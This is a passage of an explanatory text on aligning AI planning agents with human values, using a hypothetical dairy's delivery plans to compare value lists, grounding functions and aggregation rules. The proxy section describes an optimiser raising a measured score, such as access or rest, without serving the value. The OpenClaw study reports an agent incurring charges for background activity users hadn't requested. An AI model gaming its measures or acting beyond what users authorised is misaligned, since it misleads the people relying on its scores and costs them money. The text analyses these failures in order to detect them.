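The team could start from an existing list of values instead of relying on guesses and interviews. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz found that people all over the world recognise ten basic types of values but rank them differently: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting ones further apart. Achievement and benevolence, for example, often conflict.

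A shared list of values makes comparison possible. *ValueCompass* (2024), for example, uses the 56 more specific values within Schwartz's ten types to compare people with language models on four topics in seven countries. A team can also use a list to find values that nobody mentioned.

But a list this general is hard to apply to milk deliveries. Rest isn't one of the ten types, and the team could file it under security, because tired people get ill, or under hedonism. Heidari, Dignum and Jensen, who modelled a fishing village in *Simulation with Values* (2018), consider Schwartz's values too abstract to use until somebody translates them into more concrete ones. Le Dantec and colleagues (2009) warned that designers who arrive with a list may fit everything they hear into it and miss what is particular to the place.

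Enrico Liscio and colleagues developed Axies, a method for finding the values specific to a setting. It starts with texts in which people explain their opinions, such as answers to a public consultation. Software selects answers that differ from those the annotators have already read, and the annotators write down the values they find in them. The annotators then merge their lists, and the software suggests which entries overlap.

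In *What Values Should an Agent Align With?* (2022), Liscio and colleagues compared value lists made with Axies to Schwartz's list. Six annotators drew up lists for two subjects, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy, and two policy experts and 72 crowd workers evaluated them. The Axies lists were more specific to the subject and more suitable for labelling the values in people's answers, and they didn't depend much on who drew them up. This is good evidence that such lists describe what people write, but the study didn't test whether an agent using them would make better plans. Axies also requires written opinions, and the people of Village Two may not have written any.

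People mix the two kinds of value. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in research, participants often named values specific to research, such as reliability and scientific integrity, but some also mentioned sustainability, care and respect. The dairy could therefore interview people without a list, then check their answers against Schwartz's types for gaps. Starting with the list might influence the answers.

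### What OpenClaw's users wrote about

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) began with an existing list of values and had to extend it. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the end of January to late April 2026 and kept only first-person accounts of using the agent. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each post with the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved and whether the agent had met the value.

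The researchers took 12 values from a list by Friedman and colleagues. After reading 50 posts, they added nine more, including dependability, affordability and meaningful human control. These nine accounted for 60% of the 73,093 posts they analysed. Only another 704 posts fell outside all 21 values, although a language model given 21 labels may tend to pick one of them rather than create a new one. Autonomy and dependability each accounted for about a fifth of posts, and affordability for 14%.

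OpenClaw met the value at stake in 55% of posts. The rate was 77% for values concerning what the agent could do on its own, 43% for values concerning who could use it, and only 29% in posts about the work of supervising it. Users were happy to set limits before the agent started or to check its work afterwards, but they disliked being interrupted to approve a step they had already approved. Some also complained of charges for background activity they hadn't requested. Ma and colleagues conclude that designers should focus more on the conditions users set in advance, such as what the agent may spend, what it may access and when it must ask for permission.

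The percentages describe posts, so one very active user may count many times. Early adopters who post on Reddit also aren't typical of the public. The researchers checked the value labels on the same 400 posts they had used to refine the definitions, which probably makes the labelling look more accurate than it is.

For the dairy, the bigger limitation is that the study covers only users. It would leave out somebody who received a mistaken email from another person's agent. Unlike the dairy's manager, the villagers can't set conditions for the agent, so they depend on someone else to do it for them.

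### Refugee logistics in the Netherlands

In *Agent-based modelling of values*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Gore and colleagues (2020) applied all three kinds of investigation to a real distribution problem. In 2015, almost 59,000 people applied for asylum in the Netherlands, and the organisations responsible struggled to coordinate housing, support and legal decisions. Some people spent months in reception centres with few facilities. The researchers built an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which each person or organisation follows its own rules. They intended it to help the organisations discuss how their choices affected refugees and each other, and it made no real decisions.

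The researchers chose whom to include by working out which parties had caused or eased the refugees' problems. They interviewed 14 people who had received asylum, mostly men and mostly from Syria. They also spoke to organisations such as the housing agency, the justice ministry and several charities, whose representatives discussed values anonymously through a computer system. Among the values it considered most important, the group ranked careful conduct by the government second and respect fourth. Health had fallen off the list, but the group restored it after a discussion.

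The model groups Schwartz's ten value types into his four clusters: conservation (order and tradition), self-enhancement (personal success), openness to change (independence and novelty) and self-transcendence (concern for others). Each simulated refugee or organisation has a target between 0 and 100 for each cluster, which is higher the more that cluster matters to it, and a current level that falls over time. An action that serves a cluster raises the level by 100 minus the target, so refugees and organisations are hardest to satisfy in the clusters they care about most. For example, studying serves self-enhancement and adds 20 points for a refugee whose target is 80, but 80 points for one whose target is 20.

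On each simulated day, everyone first carries out any compulsory step, such as an asylum interview. Refugees with no such step, and all the organisations, then choose the available action that does most to close their largest gap between level and target. A refugee's wellbeing depends on the gaps that remain:

$$\text{wellbeing} = 100 - \text{average shortfall across the four clusters}$$

For instance, shortfalls of 40, 20, 0 and 0 give a wellbeing of 85. The model also tracks residents' opinion of how the authorities handle refugees. Wrong asylum decisions and crime lower this opinion, and refugees' volunteer work raises it.

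The researchers ran the model for 1,000 simulated days. Wellbeing was only about 20% when there were no charities, or when the charities offered activities that refugees didn't want to attend. Offering activities that people would attend was enough to avoid this, even if the charities didn't know which needs were unmet. Reaching about 80% required charities that knew which needs were unmet, residents who approved of the authorities from the start, and organisations that put openness and concern for others ahead of order and their own success. An earlier paper on the same project, *A value sensitive ABM of the refugee crisis in the Netherlands* (2019), adds that the conditions that maximised one good outcome made another worse.

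These results depend heavily on which actions the researchers assigned to which values, which they decided based on interviews and common sense. Some stakeholders objected that a language class serves self-enhancement, while the model classifies it under conservation. The paper puts the immigration service's decision to demand less documentation under openness to change in one place and under self-transcendence in another. The advice that organisations should care more about others therefore depends partly on how the researchers classified the actions. Privacy came up in the discussions but had no cluster of its own because it isn't on Schwartz's list. The simulated refugees' priorities were random numbers, not estimates from the 14 interviews.

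According to the researchers, the project still helped draw the organisations' attention to refugees' wellbeing as well as efficiency. But the stakeholders could not tell how the model arrived at its percentages for public opinion. In *On three ethical aspects*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues warn that policy models can become black boxes, and that decision-makers may use them to avoid responsibility. If the dairy's agent reported only that plan B scored 0.9 for access, the villagers would not be able to tell how it arrived at that score.

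### IEEE 7000 and its records

Companies that want a fixed procedure can follow IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

The project team first describes how the system will work, whom it will affect and how much control the company has over its partners. It then looks for values by considering the system's benefits and harms to direct and indirect stakeholders (utilitarianism), its effects on people's character (virtue ethics) and what people owe one another (duty ethics). The team also takes account of the local culture. It groups the results into clusters and ranks them. It derives *ethical value requirements*, which may concern the software or the organisation, from the most important clusters and uses a risk analysis to work out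 what the system must do.

Top managers have to take part and endorse the priorities. A value lead guides the analysis, engineers work on the design, and stakeholders, including critics of the project, contribute throughout. The main record is a *value register*, which lists the values in order of importance. Each requirement should trace back to a value in the register. At the dairy, a developer who wanted to delete the Wednesday text messages could look up why they exist and who asked for them.

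*Value-based engineering*, a practical version of the process, adds ten principles. One is that a company should be willing to abandon a system whose ethical problems it can't resolve, even if this costs money. The city of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would use the approach to improve its online portal for residents. A good register makes it easier to see how a company reached its decision, but even a perfect one doesn't prevent the company from choosing plan A.

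### Criticisms and replies

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objects to defining a value as whatever people consider important, because this doesn't separate moral values from preferences. A farmer's wish for a new tractor would count as a value, just as a villager's need for food would. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren similarly argue that without an ethical theory, designers can use the method to learn what people value but not which of those values deserve support.

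Friedman and David Hendry replied to criticism of this kind in a 2019 book, where they commit the method to human wellbeing, justice and dignity. These commitments rule out some plans, such as one that punishes a village for complaining, but they don't settle the choice between plans A and B, because the night staff's rest and the villagers' milk both contribute to wellbeing. The ethical theories in IEEE 7000 don't settle it either, since they can support different plans.

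Value-sensitive design includes a technique for narrowing the options, called *value dams and flows*. Designers first remove any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour those that many people like. If there are three plans, and some villagers strongly object to plan A and some farmers to plan B, only plan C remains, although it may be nobody's first choice. If a few people strongly object to C as well, no plan remains. The designers also decide what counts as a small percentage, and that decision can determine the result.

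This leads to the complaint that the method can hide the designer's power. Alan Borning, one of the method's founders, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that published studies should make the voices of researchers and participants more visible. For example, somebody has to choose which villagers to ask, write the questions and summarise the answers, but a report that villagers value access may sound like a plain discovery. Borning and Muller also wanted authors to present lists of values as the work of particular people in a particular culture.

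Friedman and colleagues recommend listing the project's official values, the designers' personal values and the stakeholders' values separately. UrbanSim's designers, for example, leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat economic development and other concerns even-handedly. They therefore scheduled regular reviews to check that the software did so. This is a useful precaution, but it only works if designers recognise their own leanings and are free to act against their employer's. The dairy's developer may sympathise with Village Two but not be free to act on that sympathy, because the manager can end the project.

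Participation can also be a token gesture, in which a company interviews everyone and then does what it had already planned. One sign of real influence is that something changes as a result, as when the Dutch group put health back on its list. In a project on mobile phones and safety, researchers went further and asked homeless young people to write the scenarios themselves. The dairy could pay participants for their time and publish each group's requests along with its response to them. It could also give somebody outside the cooperative the power to delay the agent's launch, so that the villagers don't have to rely on the manager's willingness to listen.

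A learned policy may behave in ways that nobody foresaw during the interviews. Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel therefore extend value-sensitive design to include monitoring a system throughout its life and redesigning it when unwanted effects appear.

### From a list of values to a choice

Value-sensitive design can give the cooperative good reasons to include income, access and rest in its comparison, and it can reveal problems, such as noise, that have simpler fixes. But choosing plan B over plan A still means more milk for the villages and less income and rest. More interviews would show how people feel about that trade-off, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it and answer to the people it leaves worse off.

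Villagers who agree that access matters may mean different things by "access". One may want the shop to have milk, while another wants to be able to afford it, and a measure that satisfies the first may not satisfy the second.

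## Giving each value a measurable meaning

Everyone the cooperative interviewed may agree that access to milk matters, but the planning agent can't use the word. Its records hold crates, routes, dates and prices, and none of them is labelled "access". A grounding turns a plan, or its outcome, into a number, and the dairy's grounding for access has so far been the share of the villages' combined demand that the plan meets. If plan $e$ sends $x_1$ crates to Village One and $x_2$ to Village Two,

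$$A_{\text{access}}(e) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{120 + 80}$$

For plan B this is 180/200, or 0.9. If the lorry breaks down on the way to Village Two, the plan still scores 0.9, but the outcome scores only 120/200, or 0.6. The agent has to choose by the plan's score because it chooses in advance, but the cooperative should judge the agent by the outcome's score.

### From a value down to a number

Ibo van de Poel's *value hierarchy* turns a named value into measurable requirements while keeping track of the reasons for them. Values are at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers work downwards, making each level more specific than the one above. If two villagers at the dairy meant different things by "access", the hierarchy would have a separate branch for each meaning.

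| Level | Milk in the shop | Milk people can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Access to food | Access to food |
| Norm | Each village's shop should have fresh milk all week | Every household should be able to afford it |
| Design requirement | Deliver at least half of each village's weekly demand by Monday noon | Keep the shop price below an agreed limit |
| Measured quantity | Crates the shop signs for, divided by crates demanded | Price per litre |

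The higher levels limit the lower ones but don't fully determine them. The word "access" doesn't imply "half of demand" or "Monday", so somebody has to choose these details and defend the choice.

Each level serves the one above it. The shop signs for crates so that the cooperative can check that the requirement is met, the requirement exists so that the shop has milk, and that matters because people need food. Tracing rules upwards helps catch mistakes. If a developer finds a rule that lorries must leave full and can't trace it to access, the rule probably serves income and belongs under that heading.

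The cooperative sells to both villages at cost under all three plans, so the second branch wouldn't distinguish the plans unless the shops raised prices in a shortage. The first branch does distinguish them, but its requirement rules out only plan A, so the agent needs the measured quantity to tell plan B from plan C.

### Values as functions

Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona have done much of the work on writing this down formally. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, treat a value as a graded preference between states of the world:

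$$\text{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s, s') \in [-1, 1]$$

A number represents how much person $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ with respect to value $v$. A positive number favours $s'$, a negative one favours $s$, and zero means that $\alpha$ is indifferent. The number has to depend on properties of the two states relevant to the value. For example, someone who cares about gender equality would compare the states on men's and women's pay and parental leave, but not on whether engineers earn over 40,000 euros. The paper requires this grounding but does not specify how to turn such properties into a preference.

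Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, grade one state at a time. The *semantics function* of a value $v$ is

$$f_v : S \to [-1, 1]$$

where $S$ is the set of possible states. A score near −1 means that the state strongly opposes the value, 0 that it is neutral and 1 that it strongly promotes it. Behind each function is a *grounding goal*, the concrete aim that a value takes on in a particular setting. Equality might mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting the chores at home. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, adds that such goals differ from the usual goals in planning software. A lorry's goal of reaching the depot is either met or not, and it disappears once the lorry arrives. A grounding goal comes in degrees and never expires, because a village that got its milk this week needs it again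 next week.

Montes and Sierra try their method on a simulated society of 200 agents who pay taxes and receive a share of the proceeds, except for ten who try to evade. They ground equality in the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same wealth to 1 when one person has it all:

$$f_{\text{equality}}(s) = 1 - 2 \times \text{Gini}(s)$$

The paper measures fairness as the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of society. This captures the idea that evaders shouldn't profit, but it is a debatable account of fairness. By this measure, perfect fairness requires someone who hid a few euros to end up in the poorest fifth, just like someone who hid a fortune, no matter how the society made them poor. The paper presents its society as a toy example, and a formula has the advantage of letting readers see what "fairness" means in it and object.

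Even a familiar concept can be measured with many formulas. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, notes that economists measure income inequality with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others. Her group is trying to learn how doctors understand medical values from cases the doctors annotate, which moves the choice of formula from the engineer to the people concerned.

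### Value taxonomies

A single function gives no hint of the alternatives that somebody rejected. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, keep them in a *value taxonomy*, which resembles van de Poel's hierarchy but is precise enough for software:

$$\mathcal{V} = (N, E, I)$$

$N$ is a set of nodes. Some are labels, such as "fairness", and others are properties that a computer can check. $E$ is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones, and properties can only come at the end of a branch. A node may have several parents, so "equal treatment" can fall under both equality and social justice. $I$ gives nodes a number for their importance, for instance between −1 (opposed) and 1 (of the greatest importance). A parent's importance must be an average of its children's.

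Their example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for small favours. A community of single mothers wanted to keep out members who asked for help and never gave any, so they defined fairness as balanced give and take. This definition didn't suit a group supporting older people, because the older people mostly ask and the volunteers mostly give. That group defined fairness as dividing the work evenly among volunteers. The general taxonomy now contains both definitions as branches, and each community decides how important the properties in them are. The group supporting older people set the importance of give and take to zero, while the single mothers liked the new definition and added it to their own.

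In principle, the software needs only the properties. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) argue in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* that people need the upper levels to discuss what a value should mean when a new group arrives. Properties can describe actions as well as results, such as a ban on lying. At the dairy, an agent would do wrong if it promised Village Two a delivery it had already cancelled, and counting crates would not reveal this.

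A behaviour's score is calculated by multiplying how far it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then dividing the sum by the number of properties. In the paper's example, a community satisfies give and take to degree 0.5 with importance 1, and even division of work to degree 0.9 with importance 0.5, so its alignment with fairness is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. The taxonomy also contains a second version of give and take, to which this community gives no importance. The paper describes deleting such nodes as an optional step that makes diagrams easier to read, but keeping this one would raise the divisor to three and reduce the score to about 0.32. Two plans scored under the same taxonomy would keep their order, but scores from different taxonomies are not comparable.

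### One word, two definitions

Suppose the cooperative weights income at 0.3, access at 0.4 and rest at 0.3. Plan B then scores 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, slightly more than plan A.

Someone from Village Two might object that a share of combined demand can look good while one village gets nothing. She could propose measuring access by the share met in the worst-served village:

$$A'_{\text{access}}(e) = \min\left\{\frac{x_1}{120},\ \frac{x_2}{80}\right\}$$

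| Plan | Access (combined demand) | Total score | Access (worst-served village) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.9 | **0.51** | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | **0.47** |

Plan C now wins. Nobody's priorities have changed, and income and rest have the same scores as before.

The new definition also hurts Village Two, which she meant it to protect, because plan C now beats plan B and gives the village 40 crates a week instead of 60. Plan B is still the best for access, but its lead over plan C has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.25, which is no longer enough to make up for its lower income and rest. The weight of 0.4 was a judgement about the old measure, and there is no reason to think it is right for the new one. If the cooperative changes a grounding, it has to ask people about the weights again.

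Who writes the groundings is therefore important. Montes and Sierra give the system's designer complete control over what a value means. Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to define the properties. At the dairy, the second arrangement would let the villagers decide that access matters, but the developer, by defining access, would then decide which plan wins, perhaps without noticing. The villagers should at least see how each candidate definition ranks some real plans before anyone adopts it.

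### Choices inside a scale

*Range.* The scale for income at the dairy runs from 0 to 20,000 euros. Another common method gives the worst available plan 0 and the best 1 on each value. With the original definition of access and the same weights, plan A then scores 0.60, plan C 0.45 and plan B 0.40, so plan A ranks first, as each of the other two did under earlier choices. This happens because rest varies only between 0.3 and 0.5, and stretching that gap to fill the whole scale makes it count five times as much.

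The stretched scale also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the agent considers a fourth plan that scores 0.2 for income, 0.2 for access and 1 for rest. It comes last, but adding it squeezes the other plans' rest scores together again, so plan B beats plan A by 0.40 to 0.39. Fixed endpoints avoid this. Montes and Sierra bound all their functions to make values easier to compare, though the same bounds don't guarantee that a step of 0.1 means as much on one scale as on another.

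A formula can also lose part of its range in a new setting. With only two parties, the Gini index can't exceed 0.5. If the dairy used Montes and Sierra's equality function to compare its two villages, a plan that gave one village everything would score 0, which is supposed to mean neutral.

Moving a scale's zero point doesn't affect the order of plans in a weighted sum, but it affects how people read the scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, plan C's total of 0.47 becomes −0.06, and a plan that seemed to do moderately well now seems to oppose the cooperative's values. Zero may also be in the wrong place. If the cooperative needs 5,000 euros a week to repay a loan, plan B's 4,000 will eventually bankrupt it, yet the plan's income score of 0.2 looks acceptable.

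*Time window.* Suppose the agent follows plan A for three weeks and plan B in the fourth. Montes and Sierra score the state at the end of a sequence, which here gives 0.75 for the worst-served village. They also mention using the average or the minimum over the whole sequence, which would give about 0.19 or 0. The average may be good enough for a loan repayment. Fresh milk doesn't keep for a month, and a delivery in the fourth week can't make up for three weeks without it, so the minimum is better there. Sierra and colleagues' formula counts every moment equally, but they note that this is only one option.

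*Stored stock.* Plan B stores 112 crates, plan C 80 and plan A none. Plan B is the most secure of the three if its stock counts as a reserve, since it would cover 56% of a week's demand in the villages, but the worst if the stock counts as potential waste. A stored crate is a reserve while it is fresh and can be delivered, and it becomes waste when a worker throws it out, so the agent needs to track its age. The cooperative should also avoid a separate penalty for holding stock, which would count storage twice because plan B's margin already includes 1,400 euros for the cold store.

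### When the measure improves and the value doesn't

A measured quantity is a *proxy*, something that usually goes along with the value and is easier to observe. In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza describe a city that measures sustainability by average water use per person. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, they describe a traffic system that measures safety by the number, type and severity of accidents. Both proxies are sensible, but recorded water use could also fall because households had drilled private wells, and accidents could fall because people had become too afraid to cycle. A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. An optimiser makes this worse because it searches through a great many plans and ranks them by score, regardless of whether they serve the value.

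The dairy's access score can be wrong because its denominator, demand, is an estimate. After a month of plan A, an agent that forecasts demand from deliveries alone will estimate the villages' demand at only 40 crates a week. Deliveries of 40 crates then meet 100% of estimated demand, so the access score rises from 0.2 to 1 and plan A's total from 0.50 to 0.82, although the villages have received no more milk than before.

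The rest score has the same weakness. If 10 of 20 shifts are at night, the score is 0.5. Adding five two-hour day shifts raises it to 0.6 without giving night workers any more sleep. Under the equality function, delivering only one crate in a hundred to each village would earn a perfect score, because both villages would be equally short.

Some failures shut out the people a rule was supposed to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp first compared how often members asked for help with how often others had chosen them to give it. Members who kept volunteering but were never picked would then lose the right to ask. Counting offers instead solves this, but it might encourage people to offer help they don't expect to give.

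Simple mistakes can do as much damage as clever optimisation. In the paper as printed, the formulas for give and take are the wrong way round. They produce a positive score when a member requests more than she offers and a negative one when she offers more than she requests, which is the opposite of what the surrounding text describes. A reader who calculated the scores for one greedy member and one generous one would notice the error at once. The dairy could run a similar check by inventing a few plans that everyone agrees are good or terrible and seeing whether the function ranks them correctly.

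Once the agent is running, signs of trouble include a score that rises while complaints stay the same, a gain that comes entirely from a change in the denominator, and deliveries that cluster at or just above a threshold, such as many villages each receiving exactly half their demand. It also helps to keep a second measure that the agent never optimises. If the agent works from crates delivered, somebody could ask the shopkeeper each week how many customers left without milk. If the two measures diverge, at least one of them no longer tracks access.

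Neither measure can capture what nobody records. Noriega and Plaza assume that the relevant state of the world can be observed and that values can be assessed from it. At the dairy, this would hold for crates, but much less for whether an elderly villager has stopped asking for milk because she is tired of being told there is none.

### Values that resist a common scale

A planning agent can add up income, access and rest if each has a score between 0 and 1, but some philosophers deny that the sum means anything. They hold that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit can measure them.

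According to an argument associated with Joseph Raz, one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. For example, a packer who lives in Village Two may think that neither one more free night a month nor a reliable supply of milk at the shop is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, adding five euros to the free night should make her prefer it, but she may well remain undecided. Assigning a number to each option can't represent this, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger than the other.

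She may not know her own preferences yet, in which case more thought or experience would produce an answer. This is surely true of some hard choices, but it is less convincing for people who have lived with both night shifts and empty shelves for years and still can't say which they prefer.

A more practical reply is that the agent has to pick a plan, and any choice trades one value for another. With the weights above and access measured by combined demand, one more crate for the villages is worth about 133 euros of margin, and freeing one shift in a hundred from overtime or night work is worth 200 euros. A manager who refuses to put a price on sleep will still choose a plan, and her choices over a year would suggest a price, or a range of prices, that nobody had examined. But the critic can accept all this. Choosing a plan doesn't show that anyone measured anything, and a price worked out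 from the decision afterwards can't justify it, because the price only records what was decided.

Noriega and Plaza list commensurability among the open problems. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that judging actions by their consequences eventually commits them to commensurable values, though not to any particular way of combining them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes the single number for a different reason. People want some things for the sake of others, and a utility function reduces this structure to one dimension, so it can express that someone values an outcome but not why. A taxonomy preserves some of the reasons because it records the path from "crates signed for" up to "access to food", but the alignment formula still reduces everything to one number.

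Treating some values as limits avoids part of the problem. Noriega and Plaza allow a value to be expressed as a *critical state*, which the system must always reach or always avoid. The dairy could rule out any plan that leaves a village without milk for two weeks running, and no amount of margin would justify an exception. Somebody still has to choose two weeks rather than one, and will probably consider the cost. But a villager can understand and dispute a limit of two weeks more easily than a weight of 0.4.

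The cooperative could also keep the three scores separate instead of adding them. It would lose nothing until it had to choose a plan, when it would need a way to state which value comes first without summing the scores.

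## Representing priorities among values

The cooperative now has three scores for each plan and needs a rule for choosing a plan, or at least a shortlist. The scores for income, access and rest, in that order, are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for plan A, (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) for plan B and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) for plan C. Different rules select different plans, and one very common rule can never select plan C.

### Weighted sums

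So far, the cooperative has tried only the weighted sum. With weights of 0.3 for income, 0.4 for access and 0.3 for rest, plan B scored 0.51 and plan A scored 0.50.

Weights fix an exchange rate between values. With the weights above, gaining 0.04 of income always makes up for losing 0.03 of access, whether the villages have nearly all the milk they need or almost none. A fixed rate suits goods with a market price. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the day's prices per kilo. A fixed rate suits access less well, because a village probably suffers more from losing its last 20 crates than from losing 20 out of 120.

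The rule can compare any two plans, and ordinary planning software can maximise the total. But it requires stakeholders to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues note people can find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. For example, a packer may have no idea how much access a point of rest is worth, but she could easily say which of three rotas she would rather work.

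Developers therefore often guess the weights, run the agent and adjust them until its behaviour looks acceptable. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that developers who work this way see only a few of the possible plans, and that engineers end up making trade-offs that somebody else, such as a government, should make. They also point out that a single total explains very little. If a household robot breaks a vase, telling its owner that swerving would have lowered the robot's total by 3.451 isn't much use. An owner who is told that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely can disagree with the estimate or with the priority.

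### Why no weights select plan C

Suppose somebody at the cooperative thinks plan C is a fair compromise and looks for weights that make the agent choose it. There aren't any. Let $T(e)$ be the total score of plan $e$. The average of the totals for plans A and B is

$$\frac{T(A) + T(B)}{2} = 0.55\,w_{\text{income}} + 0.55\,w_{\text{access}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{rest}}$$

and the total for plan C is

$$T(C) = 0.5\,w_{\text{income}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{access}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{rest}}$$

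Subtracting the second from the first leaves $0.05\,(w_{\text{income}} + w_{\text{access}})$. If income or access has any weight, this difference is positive, so plan A or plan B scores higher than plan C, because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as their average. If neither has any weight, all the weight is on rest, and plan A scores 0.5 to plan C's 0.4. Plan C therefore never comes first or ties for first.

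Trial and error won't reveal this. If the weight on rest stays at 0.3, raising the weight on access from 0.39 to 0.40 switches the agent from plan A to plan B, and the villages' deliveries jump from 40 crates to 180. A manager who adjusts the weights to find a plan in between could easily conclude that no compromise exists.

The result depends on the groundings. Plan C had the highest weighted sum earlier, when access was measured as the share of demand met in the worst-served village. Under that measure, plans A and B average 0.375 for access, less than plan C's 0.5, so the proof does not apply. Stretching or shifting a scale does not affect the proof, because it changes plan C's score and the average of the other two in the same way.

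When specialising is cheaper, it is likely that no weights will select a compromise plan. Sending half-full lorries to two places costs more than sending a full lorry to one, so a plan that serves both places a little tends to score below the average of the plans that serve only one. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, yet there may be no weights that select it.

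If the dairy alternates between plans A and B, it averages (0.55, 0.55, 0.4), which is better than plan C for income and access and no worse for rest. A defender of weighted sums could therefore argue that plan C shouldn't win. This is a good argument if people care only about averages and the scores capture everything that matters. But over two weeks, alternating sends Village Two no crates and then 60, while plan C sends it 40 each week. Alternating therefore gives Village Two less milk in total and leaves it with none for a week, and a share of combined demand doesn't reflect either problem.

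### Strict orderings

A *lexicographic* ordering ranks the values and compares plans on the most important one first, as a dictionary compares words by their first letter. The next value matters only if there is a tie. The dairy's agent chooses plan A if income or rest comes first, and plan B if access comes first. Plan C isn't the best on any single value, so no ordering selects it either.

Ranking values by importance asks very little of stakeholders, who only have to order a few words, and many researchers use this approach. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* and found that many of the frameworks rank values this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that Serramia and colleagues use an ordering of values to select the norms that fit it best, and that Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues built a learning agent that follows its value ordering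 and respects norms while pursuing its own goals.

An agent can solve a small transport problem without looking ahead if its values are suitably ordered. In a puzzle that Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) use in *Value-based Argumentation*, a farmer has to row a chicken, a bag of seeds and a dog across a river one at a time. He can't leave the chicken alone with the seeds, or the dog alone with the chicken. He cares most about keeping the seeds and the chicken, then about making progress, and last about the dog's company. If he picks the best next move each time, everything gets across. Company settles the one tie, when he could take either the dog or the seeds. However, he has to row the chicken back at one point, and he does so only because the ordering ranks returning an item above repeating an earlier position. It would be hard to know to include this detail without knowing roughly what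 a solution looks like.

The main weakness of a strict ordering is that it allows no trade-offs. If access ranks first, a plan that sent the villages 181 crates would beat plan B's 180 even if it bankrupted the cooperative and put everyone on night shifts. Because exact ties are rare when scores can take many different values, the lower values hardly ever affect the choice.

One fix is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose access takes priority over income, and differences of up to 0.05 count as ties. Plans A, B and C score 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 for access and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for income. A beats B and B beats C on income, but C beats A on access. Sorting the access scores into fixed bands avoids the circle, though two nearly identical plans can then fall into different bands.

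### Minimum levels

The cooperative could instead set a minimum for each value, discard every plan that misses any minimum, and maximise a chosen quantity among the remaining plans. A minimum of 0.35 for every value rules out plan A because of its access score and plan B because of its income and rest scores, leaving only plan C.

Plan C passes here because, under a minimum, a high score on one value can't make up for a low score on another. Any common minimum above 0.2 and up to 0.4 leaves only plan C, and a higher one leaves no plan. Minimums can also apply to only some values. If access must be at least 0.4 and the agent maximises income among the plans that meet this minimum, it compares plans B and C and chooses C.

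Minimum levels suit needs and rights, and people can more easily say what is the least they could manage with than what a point of access is worth. However, as Roijers and colleagues explain, a plan that misses any minimum ranks below every plan that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. A plan that scored (0.9, 0.9, 0.34) would therefore lose to plan C, a result few people would want.

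Minimums also need a fallback for when no plan meets them all. If half the herd falls ill, perhaps no plan will reach 0.35 on every value, and the software may stop or do something arbitrary. The cooperative should decide in advance which minimum to lower first, or tell the agent to make the largest shortfall as small as possible.

### Scoring the largest shortfall

Minimising the largest shortfall can also be the main rule. One version, the *Tchebycheff function*, starts from a target $p_i$ for each value and scores a plan mostly by the value on which it falls furthest short. If no plan exceeds a target, it is

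$$\text{score}(e) = -\max_i\, w_i\,(p_i - A_i(e)) \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,(p_i - A_i(e))$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small positive number. The second term makes sure that an improvement in any value still counts for something.

Suppose the targets are the best available scores, (0.9, 0.9, 0.5), and the weights are equal. Plan A's largest shortfall is 0.7, on access, and plan B's is also 0.7, on income. Plan C's largest shortfall is only 0.4, on both income and access, so the function selects plan C. With weights of 0.6 for income and 0.2 each for access and rest, it selects plan A instead. Roijers and colleagues report a proof that, with suitable weights, this function can select any plan that no other plan beats outright, which a weighted sum can't do.

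However, stakeholders have to agree on targets as well as weights, and moving a target can change the result. The score is also harder to explain to them than a sum. For example, a large improvement in villagers' rest may make almost no difference to the score if another value is further from its target.

### Leaving people to choose from a shortlist

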